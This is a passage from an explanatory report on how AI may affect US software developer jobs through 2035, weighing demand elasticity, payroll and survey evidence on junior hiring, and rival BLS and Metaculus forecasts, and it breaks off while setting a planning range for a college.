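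The three economists attribute the gap to the work people still have to do to review the code and prepare it for release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means neither can easily replace the other. If that estimate is right, even unlimited free code would increase the amount of finished software only to a limited extent.

Customers buy finished software, so releases are a better guide to A than commits. With an elasticity of 1.5, jobs would grow by 14% if A is 1.3, as measured by releases, or by 67% if A is 2.8, as measured by commits. With an elasticity of 0.5, jobs would fall by 12% or 40% respectively. Bottlenecks therefore reduce both the possible job losses and the possible gains. Releases are an imperfect measure too, since one may contain far more work than another. The study also covers mostly public projects rather than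 software that companies write for themselves.

### Cloth, steel and cars

Bessen's evidence that elasticities matter comes from two centuries of American manufacturing. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed roughly three times as much labour. In steel and car making, productivity and employment also rose together for decades.

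Then employment turned down. American makers of cotton and synthetic cloth had over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, while steelmakers went from over 500,000 to 100,000. Imports caused some of the losses, especially from the 1980s and 1990s onwards, but Bessen attributes most of the decline since the 1950s to technology and changing demand. His rough estimates of the price elasticity of demand show what had changed:

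| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

His explanation is that people value some uses of a product much more than others. A family will pay a high price for its first set of clothes but will buy cotton curtains only if cloth is cheap. When cloth is expensive, each price cut makes many new uses worthwhile. Once people have all the clothes and curtains they want, further price cuts hardly increase sales.

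The same could happen to software. Suppose a town's businesses would buy ten apps a year at $100,000 each. Each app takes one developer a year to build, and developers' pay is the only cost. The price then halves three times as developers become more productive.

| Price of an app | Apps bought a year | Developers needed |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 10 | 10 |
| $50,000 | 30 | 15 |
| $25,000 | 44 | 11 |
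| $12,500 | 48 | 6 |

A forecaster who saw only the first price cut would project strong job growth, because the elasticity of demand was about 1.6. It fell to 0.6 for the second cut and 0.1 for the third. Employment reaches the turning point, where it starts to fall, sooner when productivity grows fast. Cotton took more than a century to get there, but software could take much less time if AI cuts its cost several times over in a decade.

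Bessen's model closely fits the history of all three industries, but he fitted it to demand that had already peaked. It can't predict how many uses for software remain. His argument, made in 2019, also covers only the next ten or twenty years, so it may stop applying before the current BLS projection ends.

### How strongly demand for software responds

The best evidence for elastic demand is that developers have become much more productive before without losing jobs. In his March 2026 report on developer jobs, Bessen calculated that real software output per developer rose by 150% from 2003 to 2025, while total output grew faster, at about 9.3% a year. Output per developer grew by 3.9% a year until 2022 and by 6.0% a year in the next three years. Given this history, he doubts that another 50% gain in productivity would reduce the number of jobs.

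He describes demand as elastic but doesn't estimate the elasticity, which can be roughly calculated from his numbers. If prices fell by 6.0% a year in step with productivity, and cheaper software caused all of the 9.3% growth in output, the elasticity would be about 1.5. With the slower productivity growth before 2022, it would be 2.3.

But cheaper software can't have caused all of that growth. Over those years people bought smartphones, shops moved online and incomes rose, which would have increased demand for software even if prices hadn't fallen. If demand would have grown by 5% a year anyway, an elasticity of 0.7 is enough to explain the rest of the growth since 2022. If growth from other causes exceeded about 3% a year, demand for software was inelastic, and developers gained jobs despite their rising productivity. Bessen's history is good evidence that demand has grown fast, but it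 doesn't show how much of that growth came from falling prices.

*AI Isn't Coming for Tech Jobs—Yet*, written in June 2023 by Mann, a professional forecaster, reached a much lower number. Mann had no good data on the elasticity for developers' work, so he assumed 0.25, based on estimates of 0.15 to 0.7 for labour in general. Those estimates measure how employers respond to wages, so they are a poor substitute for how customers respond to the price of software. With Mann's elasticity and the 25% productivity gain he expected, the formula gives 15% fewer jobs.

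Mann's examples show why it is hard to guess how demand will respond. An online shop employs three programmers at $100,000 each and is considering a system to recommend products, which would add $150,000 a year to its profits. The system would take two more programmers, so it would lose money. With AI, four programmers can do the work of five, so the shop hires one. A second company also employs three programmers but has barely enough work for them. With AI, it needs only two. The elasticity of demand depends on how many companies resemble the shop, and no survey lists the projects that companies have turned down.

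Demirer and colleagues provide some direct evidence about customers by tracking the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a site for downloading software. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in the Apple and Chrome stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't. More of the new apps fail to attract even a modest audience. The economists can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people need time to discover them.

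That counts against the idea that people have a large unmet demand for apps. It is weaker evidence about developer jobs, since most developers write software for businesses, and we can learn little from these stores about how much more business software a hospital or an insurer would want.

### The case for more developers

Optimists often cite the Jevons paradox. In the nineteenth century, the economist William Stanley Jevons predicted that more efficient steam engines would increase coal use, because people would find more uses for steam power. *The Dark Side of the Jevons Paradox* says that coal use did rise, and applies the same reasoning to programmers. If one programmer can do the work of five, software becomes cheap enough for many more customers. In the formula, the paradox is the case where e is above 1.

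In a Fortune commentary (2026), a company argues that large software firms will keep shrinking their teams. In its view, new demand might come from small businesses and single departments of big companies, as they discover that one developer with AI can serve as their whole software team. Jobs would then move from the firms whose layoffs make the news to firms that never employed a developer before.

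Some people who make this argument have a stake in it. In May 2026 GitLab, which sells tools to software teams, announced job cuts and, in the same announcement, predicted that demand for software would expand as the cost of producing it collapses. The developer and blogger Willison (2026) shares GitLab's hope but warns that a business that depends on a growing number of developers has a strong incentive to believe the number will grow.

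AI as Normal Technology's *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* divides software work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering a working product that someone takes responsibility for. It argues that AI has sped up the building, but that companies still need people who understand the business well enough to make the decisions and take responsibility. Once AI can make a decision well, every competitor can make it too, so people move on to harder decisions that still give their company an advantage. The essay compares the future engineer to a crane operator, who supervises a machine that does the heavy lifting.

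The essay also calls demand for software highly elastic. Farm jobs disappeared as farming became more productive because people can eat only so much, but according to the essay, demand for software has no such limit. The amount of code in use has grown a millionfold, and the number of people employed as programmers has risen from almost none around 1950 to millions.

The account of what engineers do is persuasive, and the findings on releases support it. The claim about elasticity is weaker, because the spread of computers would have created millions of programming jobs even if code had never become cheaper to write. The account of engineers' work also weakens the elasticity claim. If deciding and delivering still take people as long as before, finished software can't become much cheaper, and demand will grow less than the fall in the cost of coding suggests.

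### Software that needs no developer

The strongest reply to the optimists is that people will want far more software, but developers won't necessarily be the ones who make it. The formula divides the extra demand by output per developer, so it counts every unit of software as work for a developer, however little time it takes. Once AI can finish some software unaided, demand for that software creates no developer jobs.

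Suppose again that output per developer doubles and e is 1.5, so developer jobs would grow by 41%. If AI makes 30% of all software without a developer, that growth disappears. If AI makes half, the number of developers falls by 29%, even though customers buy almost three times as much software as before.

#### Customers who build their own

Workers in other jobs may take over some of developers' work first. *Jevons Inversion* argues that anyone competent with Excel understands data and logic well enough to describe a program to an AI agent and check that it works. A tool for one person doesn't need the documentation, support or capacity for thousands of users that make commercial software expensive. The essay predicts far more software and more people making it, but fewer jobs for developers who build similar applications at one company after another. Developers of databases and security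 systems would be safer, because mistakes there do much more damage.

Malo and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of organisations in which 32% of respondents said they had decided against at least one software purchase because they could build what they needed with coding agents. The survey doesn't measure how much money was involved or whether the replacements worked well. The companies' own developers may have built the replacements, which would move developer jobs from software sellers to their customers instead of removing them.

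AI as Normal Technology argues that amateurs are unlikely to take over software development, because earlier tools meant to let everyone program never removed the need for skilled judgement. But this argument applies mainly to software that many people depend on. A manager who wants a one-off report can often judge for herself whether the report is right.

#### When AI finishes the job

Bessen accepted in 2019 that demand no longer supports jobs once machines replace workers completely, but he considered complete replacement rare. Of 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, he found only one, elevator operator, that disappeared largely because of automation. In 2026 he still expected people to design and check new software "for the near future". That expectation depends on what AI can do, and the length of task that AI models can complete has been doubling every few months.

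*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* explains why the change could come suddenly. Suppose a worker does 20 tasks, and automating one of them costs her company $10 million. If the other 19 still need a person, the company saves some of her time but keeps paying her. If the other 19 are already automated, the company saves her whole salary, so it has a much stronger reason to spend the money. A reader of the article concluded that such workers might become more and more valuable until employers suddenly no longer need them. Years of rising pay and employment would then be poor evidence that a job was safe.

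*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a milder version, in a labour market where AI can fill jobs itself. With an elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points, whereas the basic formula would predict more jobs. At an elasticity of 4, unemployment rose by only 0.7 points, and at 8 by 0.3. AI ended up doing about a third of the work in every case, but with very elastic demand, firms grew enough to keep almost all their human workers. The result depends on how the simulation represents firms and hiring, so the exact thresholds don't carry over to software. Still, it shows that an elasticity just above 1 may do little to protect human jobs once AI can fill the ones that new demand creates.

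### How to tell which account is right

In the basic formula, all the money that customers spend on software goes to developers as wages, so total spending and employment change by the same factor. If they change by different factors, the cause is something the formula leaves out. It is therefore more informative to look at prices, spending and jobs together than at any one of them alone.

| Software prices | Total spending on software | Developer jobs | Likeliest explanation |
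|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | Rises | Rise | Demand is strong, and the extra software still takes developers |
| Fall | Falls | Fall | Customers don't want much more software at lower prices |
| Fall | Rises | Fall | AI or other workers make the extra software |
| Hold steady | Holds steady | Fall | Sellers keep the savings as profit |

A recession can produce the second pattern for a year or two, so forecasters should check whether it lasts longer than that. Spending figures can also miss software that customers build for themselves. Malo and colleagues found that purchased software's share of American investment was still growing in 2026, which is evidence against a broad move away from buying software. They suggest tracking whether people keep using the alternatives to commercial products, because a new program doesn't replace a commercial one if nobody uses it.

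Evidence from individual companies is available earlier but is narrower. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) compared firms whose scheduled contract reviews with GitHub came earlier with firms whose reviews came later. They used the timing of reviews because a review made it easier to buy Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant. They estimate that adopting Copilot because of a review cut a firm's quarterly hiring of technical staff by 29% after a year. Departures and the total number of technical staff didn't change measurably.

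At those firms, any extra demand for software in the first year was too small to offset the labour saved. But a year is little time to start new projects, and cheaper software could create jobs at other firms, including customers that hire their first developer. It could also destroy jobs at competitors that lose business to the firms with Copilot. The 29% therefore can't be turned into an elasticity for the whole market.

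The most direct way to test whether AI works unaided is to measure how many hours people spend on each finished product and how many products need none of their time. Google's figure for DeepMind is a rough substitute. It shows that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The other 12% is well below the 30% that would cancel the job growth in the example, and AI can complete a single code change alone much more easily than a whole product. If companies published the same figure for finished products each year, a forecaster could see the unaided share nearing the level that would cancel job growth while developer jobs were still growing.

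## Testing the projection against hiring and employment data

Nobody can fully check the official projection before 2035, but students and colleges have to make decisions now. Hiring and employment data offer an early, incomplete test. In these data, the number of young developers has fallen at many American employers while the total number of developers is still growing, so the result depends heavily on which figure one uses.

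### The path from 2025 to 2035

If the 10.2% growth that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects for 2025–35 came at the same rate every year, that rate would be:

1.102^(1/10) − 1 ≈ 0.0098, or 0.98% a year

This would add about 17,000 jobs in the first year and bring the total to about 1,734,600 in 2026. The table compares this path with two others.

| Year | Growth of 10.2% by 2035 | No growth | Fall of 10% by 2035 |
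|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1,734,600 | 1,717,800 | 1,699,800 |
| 2028 | 1,768,600 | 1,717,800 | 1,664,400 |
| 2030 | 1,803,300 | 1,717,800 | 1,629,600 |
| 2035 | 1,892,600 | 1,717,800 | 1,546,000 |

In 2026, the steady projected path is only 1% above no growth. That path is only a benchmark, because employment could fall until 2028, then recover and still match the projection.

### Why one or two years of data settle little

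The household survey reaches few developers. Developers hold about 1% of American jobs, so a survey covering 50,000 workers would include roughly 500 of them. By chance alone, that number could easily be off by 45, or 9%, while a year of growth on the projected path would add only five. Averaging the monthly surveys over a year reduces the error, but less than it would with independent samples, because BLS interviews the same households several times. If 40 of the 500 developers were aged 22 to 25, their number could easily be off by 30%.

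The employer survey behind the official count is much larger, but BLS combines three years of answers to get reliable figures for individual occupations. If companies suddenly cut developers' share of their staff, only about a third of the answers in the next estimate would reflect it. BLS also publishes the count late. Its 2025 figure came out in August 2026, so a student who began a degree that autumn will probably have finished her first year before the 2026 figure comes out.

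Changes in job title can be as large as the growth being measured. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of developers rose by 24,000 and the number of programmers fell by 10,400. If all 10,400 had only changed title from programmer to developer, that would equal more than seven months of growth on the projected path. Together, the two occupations grew by 0.7% that year.

### Faster sources and their gaps

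Other data react sooner, but each source leaves something out.

| Source | Typical delay | Strength | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job advertisements | Days | React as soon as employers change their plans | Whether anyone got the job |
| Payroll records | One or two months | Millions of workers, with age and job title | New firms, the self-employed and jobs abroad |
| Household survey | About a month | Includes the unemployed and self-employed | Reliable figures for young developers |
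| Government payroll-tax records | Several months | Cover nearly all employers | Occupation |
| Graduates' employment and earnings | A year or more | Follow the people who took a particular degree | Jobs that went to people with other degrees |
| Employer survey | About a year | Supplies the official count | Sudden changes |

Job advertisements have become harder to interpret as a measure of hiring. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026), from a company that sells workforce data, reports that the number of advertisements per hire rose by 264% in a year. If the number of advertisements had stayed the same, hiring would have fallen by 73%. AI may be part of the reason, since employers who can write an advertisement in seconds may post jobs they are in no hurry to fill.

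The tracker also shows demand for the most AI-exposed roles falling further behind demand for the least exposed, by 8.6 percentage points in a year. But AI is very unlikely to have started this trend. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes a study by Iscenko and Millet in which job advertisements for exposed occupations began falling more than those for other occupations in 2022, and ChatGPT was not released until the end of that November.

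### What payroll records show about young developers

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, mainly using the scores of Eloundou and colleagues, and compared workers of the same age across the groups.

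The first version of the study, from August 2025, reported that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which tracks the same kind of data monthly, still showed large declines for this age group in July 2026. It also showed modest declines for the next-youngest developers and growth among older ones.

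The latest version of the study gives a similar figure, 19%, but it covers all young workers in exposed occupations. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

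Successive versions of the study have put the decline at 13%, 16% and 19%. The first two figures came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm, and the third is a plain comparison, so the three can't be read as a trend. By the plain comparison, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has widened by four percentage points in about a year. The economists also warn that the model's results have become more sensitive to how they process the data.

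Employers caused the gap mostly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more. Young workers became less likely to leave their employers in both exposed and other jobs. The losses were largest in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to Claude, while employment held steady or grew where people mostly work on tasks with it.

#### Do the results hold outside ADP's customers?

ADP's customers are larger than average, and the study leaves out firms that opened or closed during the period, such as a small start-up that hired its first developers in 2024. Including these firms gave similar results, but ADP has few very small customers.

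The American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau, provides weaker support for the ADP results. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment at ADP's customers grew by 13 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. In the survey, the difference was two points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that changes in how the Census Bureau weights survey responses explain part of the discrepancy.

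However, the two sources nearly agree for professional, information and financial firms, where the gap is 23 points at ADP's customers and 21 points in the survey. At least half of all developers work in these industries, so the payroll evidence is probably more reliable for developers than for exposed jobs in general.

### Why the Yale study finds no disruption

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, tracks how workers are spread across occupations to see whether AI is changing the whole labour market. If AI were replacing people on a large scale, the share of workers in jobs exposed to AI should fall. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* reports that this share stayed steady for 33 months after ChatGPT appeared. The mix of occupations changed slightly faster than it did at the same stage of the spread of computers and the internet, but the faster change began before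 ChatGPT. In an update on 14 October 2026, the lab still found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

The Yale and Stanford findings are compatible, because even a sharp fall in junior software jobs would barely change the national job mix. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employment in the ADP sample. Developers hold about 1% of American jobs. If the same share of developers are aged 22 to 25, a 20% fall in their number would affect about 15 in every 100,000 workers. The Yale researchers acknowledge that their method could miss an effect that is small and just beginning, though it would detect a widespread one.

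Their result is strong evidence against an economy-wide upheaval, but it provides almost no information about junior developers. Massenkoff and McCrory's finding of no clear rise in unemployment among exposed workers has the same limitation, as does the Chicago Fed paper's finding of job growth where Copilot was most useful.

### Fewer hires, lower pay or both?

Other research also supports the view that the change is mainly in hiring. In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, Ahn and Carollo (2026) used national surveys of households and job openings. They found that since large language models arrived, the chances of finding a job or moving to a new one have fallen more for workers with high AI exposure and adoption than for other groups.

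By contrast, Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo, found in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* that real wage growth had fallen by 6.7% in the occupations where people use Claude most, with no detectable effect on employment. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, and they think employers are saving on pay instead of cutting jobs. But because they compared whole occupations, employment growth among older workers could have hidden a fall among young ones. The wage effect was also largest for low earners and not significant for top earners. Most developers are well paid, so the study isn't good evidence about their wages.

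*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, follows people by what they studied. Among new graduates in the most AI-exposed subjects, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%. Part of the loss in earnings came from graduates taking jobs in lower-paying sectors. A study of graduates includes someone who trained to write software and now works in a shop, whom a payroll study of developers would miss.

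### Other explanations for the hiring slump

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis without computer occupations and found almost the same gap for workers aged 22 to 25. Leaving out technology firms reduced the gap only slightly. A slump in the technology industry therefore can't explain the whole decline in exposed jobs. But because the first test excludes developers, it doesn't show why there are fewer young developers, and the other explanations for that decline remain possible.

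#### Interest rates

American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates make it less attractive to pay developers now for a product that will earn money years later. Higher rates therefore fit the early fall in job advertisements, but they fit the later data poorly, because the gap for young workers kept widening until mid-2026 although rates had stabilised and then fallen.

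Brynjolfsson and colleagues also controlled for each occupation's usual sensitivity to interest rates. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations stayed at 18%. This check is weaker than it looks, because the sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods.

#### Over-hiring in 2021–22

Companies that hired too many developers during the pandemic would have needed fewer new ones afterwards. This is a good explanation for low hiring in 2023 but a poor one for 2026, because a surplus shrinks as people leave. BLS expects about 4.5% of developers and testers to leave their occupation each year, so even a 10% surplus would disappear in a little over two years if companies didn't replace them.

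The wider payroll data also suggest that the pandemic explains only part of the decline. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, young workers in the most exposed jobs gained about 13 percentage points on those in the least exposed jobs. They had lost that gain by November 2022 and have lost another 17 points since.

#### Tax treatment of software costs

Until 2022, an American company could deduct the full cost of developing software from its taxable income in the same year. From 2022, it had to spread the deduction over five years, or 15 for work done abroad. A start-up that earned $1 million and spent it all on developers in the United States could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, so it owed tax on $900,000 it had already spent. At the 21% corporate rate, the bill was $189,000, more than the median developer earns in a year.

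The tax rule probably held back hiring, especially at young companies with little cash. Congress restored the immediate deduction for work done in the United States in 2025. If junior hiring at software firms is still weak in 2027, the old rule will no longer be a convincing explanation.

#### Offshoring and remote work

Offshoring may explain some of the loss of junior developer jobs, because American companies can often hire junior developers abroad for less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment also weakened for young people in AI-exposed jobs that can't easily be done from abroad or from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, so offshoring isn't the only cause across the economy. But software is easy to write from anywhere, and American payroll records can't show whether a junior job lost in Seattle moved to Bangalore.

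Remote work may also make companies less willing to hire juniors, who are harder to train from a distance. The economists Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent effect of AI in data from online professional profiles and job advertisements. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to payroll records, the link to AI became stronger once they allowed for remote work. The disagreement must come from the data or from how each team identified junior workers.

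#### Education

The most serious challenge to the AI explanation is that the gap falls from 18% to 9% after adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. Or AI may be especially good at the knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Either explanation could apply to developers, since most have degrees.

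#### How much is due to AI

According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, with the broadest set of controls, the decline in exposed occupations becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and the earlier declines probably had causes other than AI.

AI is a more likely cause for the period since 2024. Raymond and Dillon's study of firms that adopted Copilot found the same pattern as the payroll records, with less hiring but no measurable change in departures. Their method comes closer to isolating AI's effect because all the firms faced the same interest rates and tax law. But none of these studies estimates how much each cause contributed to the 20% fall in the number of young developers, so it would be a mistake to attribute all of it to AI.

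### How total employment can grow while entry-level hiring falls

Suppose 80 of 1,000 developers are aged 22 to 25 because 20 people enter the occupation at 22 each year. Employers then cut the yearly intake by 30%, to 14. Twenty people still turn 26 and leave the young group each year, so it shrinks by six a year. After two years and eight months, the group has fallen by 20%, to 64, though nobody has lost a job.

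Meanwhile, the group of 920 older developers still gains 20 people a year from the young group. In a weak labour market, fewer older developers leave for other work, and some people move into software from other occupations. If the older group grows by 5%, to 966, the total reaches 1,030. This 3% growth is slightly more than the projected path requires over the same period.

This can't continue for long. From the fifth year, only 14 people a year, instead of 20, turn 26 and join the older group. Employers would then have to hire more juniors, recruit more people from other occupations or manage with fewer developers. If the cut in junior hiring began around 2023, fewer developers would join the experienced group from about 2027, well within the period of the BLS projection.

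### What this means for someone starting a degree now

A student who enrolled in autumn 2026 can't reliably judge her chances of getting a developer job in 2030 from 10.2% growth in the number of those jobs, because the total can grow when experienced people stay longer.

Hiring in 2026 is not a reliable guide to hiring in 2030 either. If high interest rates and earlier over-hiring caused most of the slump, junior jobs should recover before she graduates, but if AI is the main cause, employers may have even less work for beginners by then.

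The first job also matters for later ones. In *On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths*, Gaur (2026) gives programming as an example of early work that may prepare people for management, which is less exposed to AI. Using LinkedIn résumés, Gaur finds that young workers quickly move to better-paid and less routine occupations in their first ten years of work. Someone who can't get a junior job may therefore lose access to later jobs that AI hasn't affected. For this student, the recent employment record of a college's graduates is more useful than the national total, particularly if it shows how many found work in software.

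### Signals to watch

The table lists results that could appear over the next few years. It compares each specific count with the steady path of 0.98% a year.

| Signal | What it would show about the projection |
|---|---|
| The official count for 2026 is close to 1,734,600 | Very little, since the figure for no growth is only 1% lower |
| The official count for 2028 is still about 1,717,800 | Employment is 3% behind the path and would need to grow by 1.4% a year to catch up |
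| Developers decline, but developers and programmers together grow | Changes of job title may explain the decline, so the projection for software work as a whole could still be right |
| Developers over 35 begin to decline in payroll records | The projection is in serious doubt, because growth among older developers has been supporting the total |
| Developers aged 22 to 25 keep declining while older ones increase | The total may stay on the path for now, but it becomes harder to reach by 2035 |
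| Hiring of juniors recovers while AI use keeps rising | Interest rates, over-hiring or tax probably caused much of the slump, and the projection becomes more plausible |
| Advertisements recover but hiring does not | Nothing reliable, because employers may be advertising jobs they don't fill |
| More computing graduates take jobs outside software | Employers have too few junior jobs for them, even if the projected total proves right |
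| The Yale job mix begins to change much faster | Disruption has spread well beyond software, and the projections for many other occupations are in doubt too |

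## Comparing rival forecasts and planning with a range

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects 10.2% more software developers in 2035 than in 2025. Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that collects and scores predictions, expect 10.4% fewer. The forecasts differ by about 354,000 jobs. A college setting its computer science intake for 2027 must decide before it knows which forecast is closer, but it can assess how reliable each one is and choose a plan that would work reasonably well under either.

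### The crowd forecast on Metaculus

Anyone can add a prediction to Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*. Five professional forecasters, whom the site chose for their accuracy on at least 75 earlier questions, also contribute and must explain their reasoning. Each person spreads probability over the possible outcomes, and the site combines the forecasts into a median that gives more weight to recent ones. The table compares Metaculus' forecasts for software developers on 5 December 2026 with the BLS projection, assuming a steady growth rate. All changes are from 2025.

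| Year | Low (25th percentile) | Median | High (75th percentile) | Forecasters | BLS, steady growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | −6.5% | −1.4% | +2.5% | 42 | +2.0% |
| 2030 | −21.9% | −6.7% | +5.3% | 45 | +5.0% |
| 2035 | −31.8% | −10.4% | +4.9% | 61 | +10.2% |

The crowd gives a 25% chance that the result will be below the low figure and a 25% chance that it will be above the high figure. For 2035, it therefore gives less than a 25% chance that developer jobs will grow as much as BLS projects, and a 25% chance that almost a third or more of the jobs will disappear.

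Metaculus will use the BLS employer survey to settle its question *What will the percent change in people employed as software developers*. It will keep to the 2025 job categories even if BLS revises them, so that a change of classification doesn't decide the result. But the survey leaves out the self-employed, whom BLS includes in its projection. The Metaculus number may therefore be lower partly because more developers work for themselves. They would drop out of the count while still writing software for a living.

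#### How far the crowd has already moved

In the first round of forecasting, Metaculus reported that the most vulnerable occupations would shrink by 17.2% by 2035. That was the average for the three occupations with the worst forecasts, which were software developers, financial specialists and sales representatives for services. The same three still have the worst forecasts, but their average decline is now 9.6%. A plan based on the first figure would already need revising, because the crowd's forecast moved by 7.6 percentage points within months. BLS changed its developer projection by less between its last two editions, lowering it by 5.6 points.

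A single forecaster's comment is an even less reliable guide to what the crowd thinks. Ľuboš Saloky, one of the five professionals, expected total American employment to fall by about 11% by 2035, while the crowd's median forecast is a fall of 2.2%.

#### How much of the gap is about AI

Metaculus also asked people to suppose that AI stops improving at roughly its 2026 level. Under that assumption, their median forecast for total employment in 2035 changes from a 2.2% decrease to a 0.7% increase, while BLS projects a 3.5% increase. About half of the gap between the crowd and BLS remains even without further AI progress. That remaining difference could come from the spread of existing AI or from different views about the economy. The comparison is rough because fewer people answered the question about stagnation.

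The crowd expects developers' median hourly pay to be 9.7% higher in 2035, compared with 3.0% for all employees, even though it expects fewer developers. Both forecasts could be right if employers mainly cut junior jobs, because the median rises when the lowest-paid people leave. A college therefore can't assume that the pay forecast is good news for its graduates.

Metaculus reports that events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. But it acknowledges that its questions usually close in much less than ten years, so its good record is weak evidence about ten-year job forecasts. BLS has published accuracy scores for forecasts of that length going back decades.

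### Economists, employers and language models

#### The Forecasting Research Institute study

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. They also surveyed 38 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. Most questions were about the whole economy in 2030 and 2050. For example, the median economist expected the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one to fall from 62.6% to 61.0% by 2030.

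In the study, each economist saw ten of 43 broad occupational groups, ranked them and marked which would grow by 2030. The answers show how many economists expect a group to grow, but not by how much, so the study has no growth percentage for software developers. Developers are also grouped with database and network specialists.

The study's three scenarios for AI in 2030 are more useful for planning, because each includes a test for software work:

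- In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. Economists gave this a 38.6% chance on average.
- In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that would take five days. They gave this 47.4%.
- In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms every freelance software engineer. They gave this 14.0%.

These probabilities are likely out of date for software. By November 2026, public models in METR's tests succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person 27 hours. Freelance jobs are messier than METR's tasks, and the scenarios require AI to be as cheap and reliable as a person. Even so, the software part of the slow scenario seems close to coming true about four years early, so a planner should give that scenario less weight than the economists did.

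Karger and colleagues also found that disagreement among economists came more from different views of how highly capable AI would affect the economy than of how quickly AI would improve. If this is right, a college can't narrow its range much by following news about AI models. It also needs evidence about how employers and customers use them.

Superforecasters have answered questions about world politics accurately for several years, but nobody yet knows whether this skill extends to jobs and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, plans to check which group predicted most accurately, but the earliest economic forecasts are for 2030.

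#### The World Economic Forum survey

The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2027* (2026) covers the expectations of more than 1,500 employers in 55 economies for the period up to 2032. Employers expected web developers and software testers to be among the fastest-declining jobs, and AI and machine learning specialists to be among the fastest-growing. They disagreed about programming skills, with 24% expecting to use them less.

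These warnings are about two jobs close to software development and are not a rival forecast to the BLS figure. The survey is global, and the official American classification has no category for machine learning specialists. The surveyed employers also average about 16,000 workers each. If new developer jobs appear mainly at small firms hiring their first developer, as some optimists expect, the survey will mostly miss them. The answers describe employers' current expectations, which they can abandon in the next recession.

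#### A test of language models

A student may ask an AI model how many developers there will be. In *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs*, Osborn, Valecha and colleagues (2025) tested how well three models forecast an index of job advertisements from the job site Indeed. They gave the models data for 55 sectors from 2020 to 2023 and asked them to predict 2024 and 2025. For comparison, they used a moving average, which repeats the mean of the last three values.

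The index measures the change in advertisements since February 2020, in percentage points. The table gives the typical error, calculated as the square root of the average squared error.

| | Yearly data | Quarterly data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, best result | 26 points | 35 points |
| Moving average | 39 points | 23 points |

On yearly data, the model beat an easy benchmark. An average of the last three years includes the hiring boom of 2021–22, so it was bound to be too high for 2024. An average of the last three quarters leaves out the boom, and it beat every model.

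The results also depended heavily on the wording of the request. GPT-4o-mini did best on yearly data when the researchers asked for growth factors instead of levels, but the same request on quarterly data produced an average squared error with 30 digits. In a second test, on the World Economic Forum's estimates of AI jobs, the models did better over five years than over two. Osborn and colleagues explain that the five-year test overlapped with the models' training data, so a model could have reproduced the answer from that data instead of predicting it.

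Today's models are far more capable than the three in the study and might forecast much better. But testing a ten-year forecast takes ten years, unless researchers use a model trained only on data from before that decade. Until someone has run such a test, no track record supports an AI model's figure for 2035, however well the model explains its reasoning.

### Setting a range for a college

Suppose a college admits 200 computer science students a year and is considering admitting 300 from autumn 2027. The first larger class would graduate in 2031. The college can build its range in five steps.

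#### Start from the official figure and widen it

BLS projects growth of 10.2%. Its average error for large occupations, about 12%, turns this into a range from −2% to +25%.

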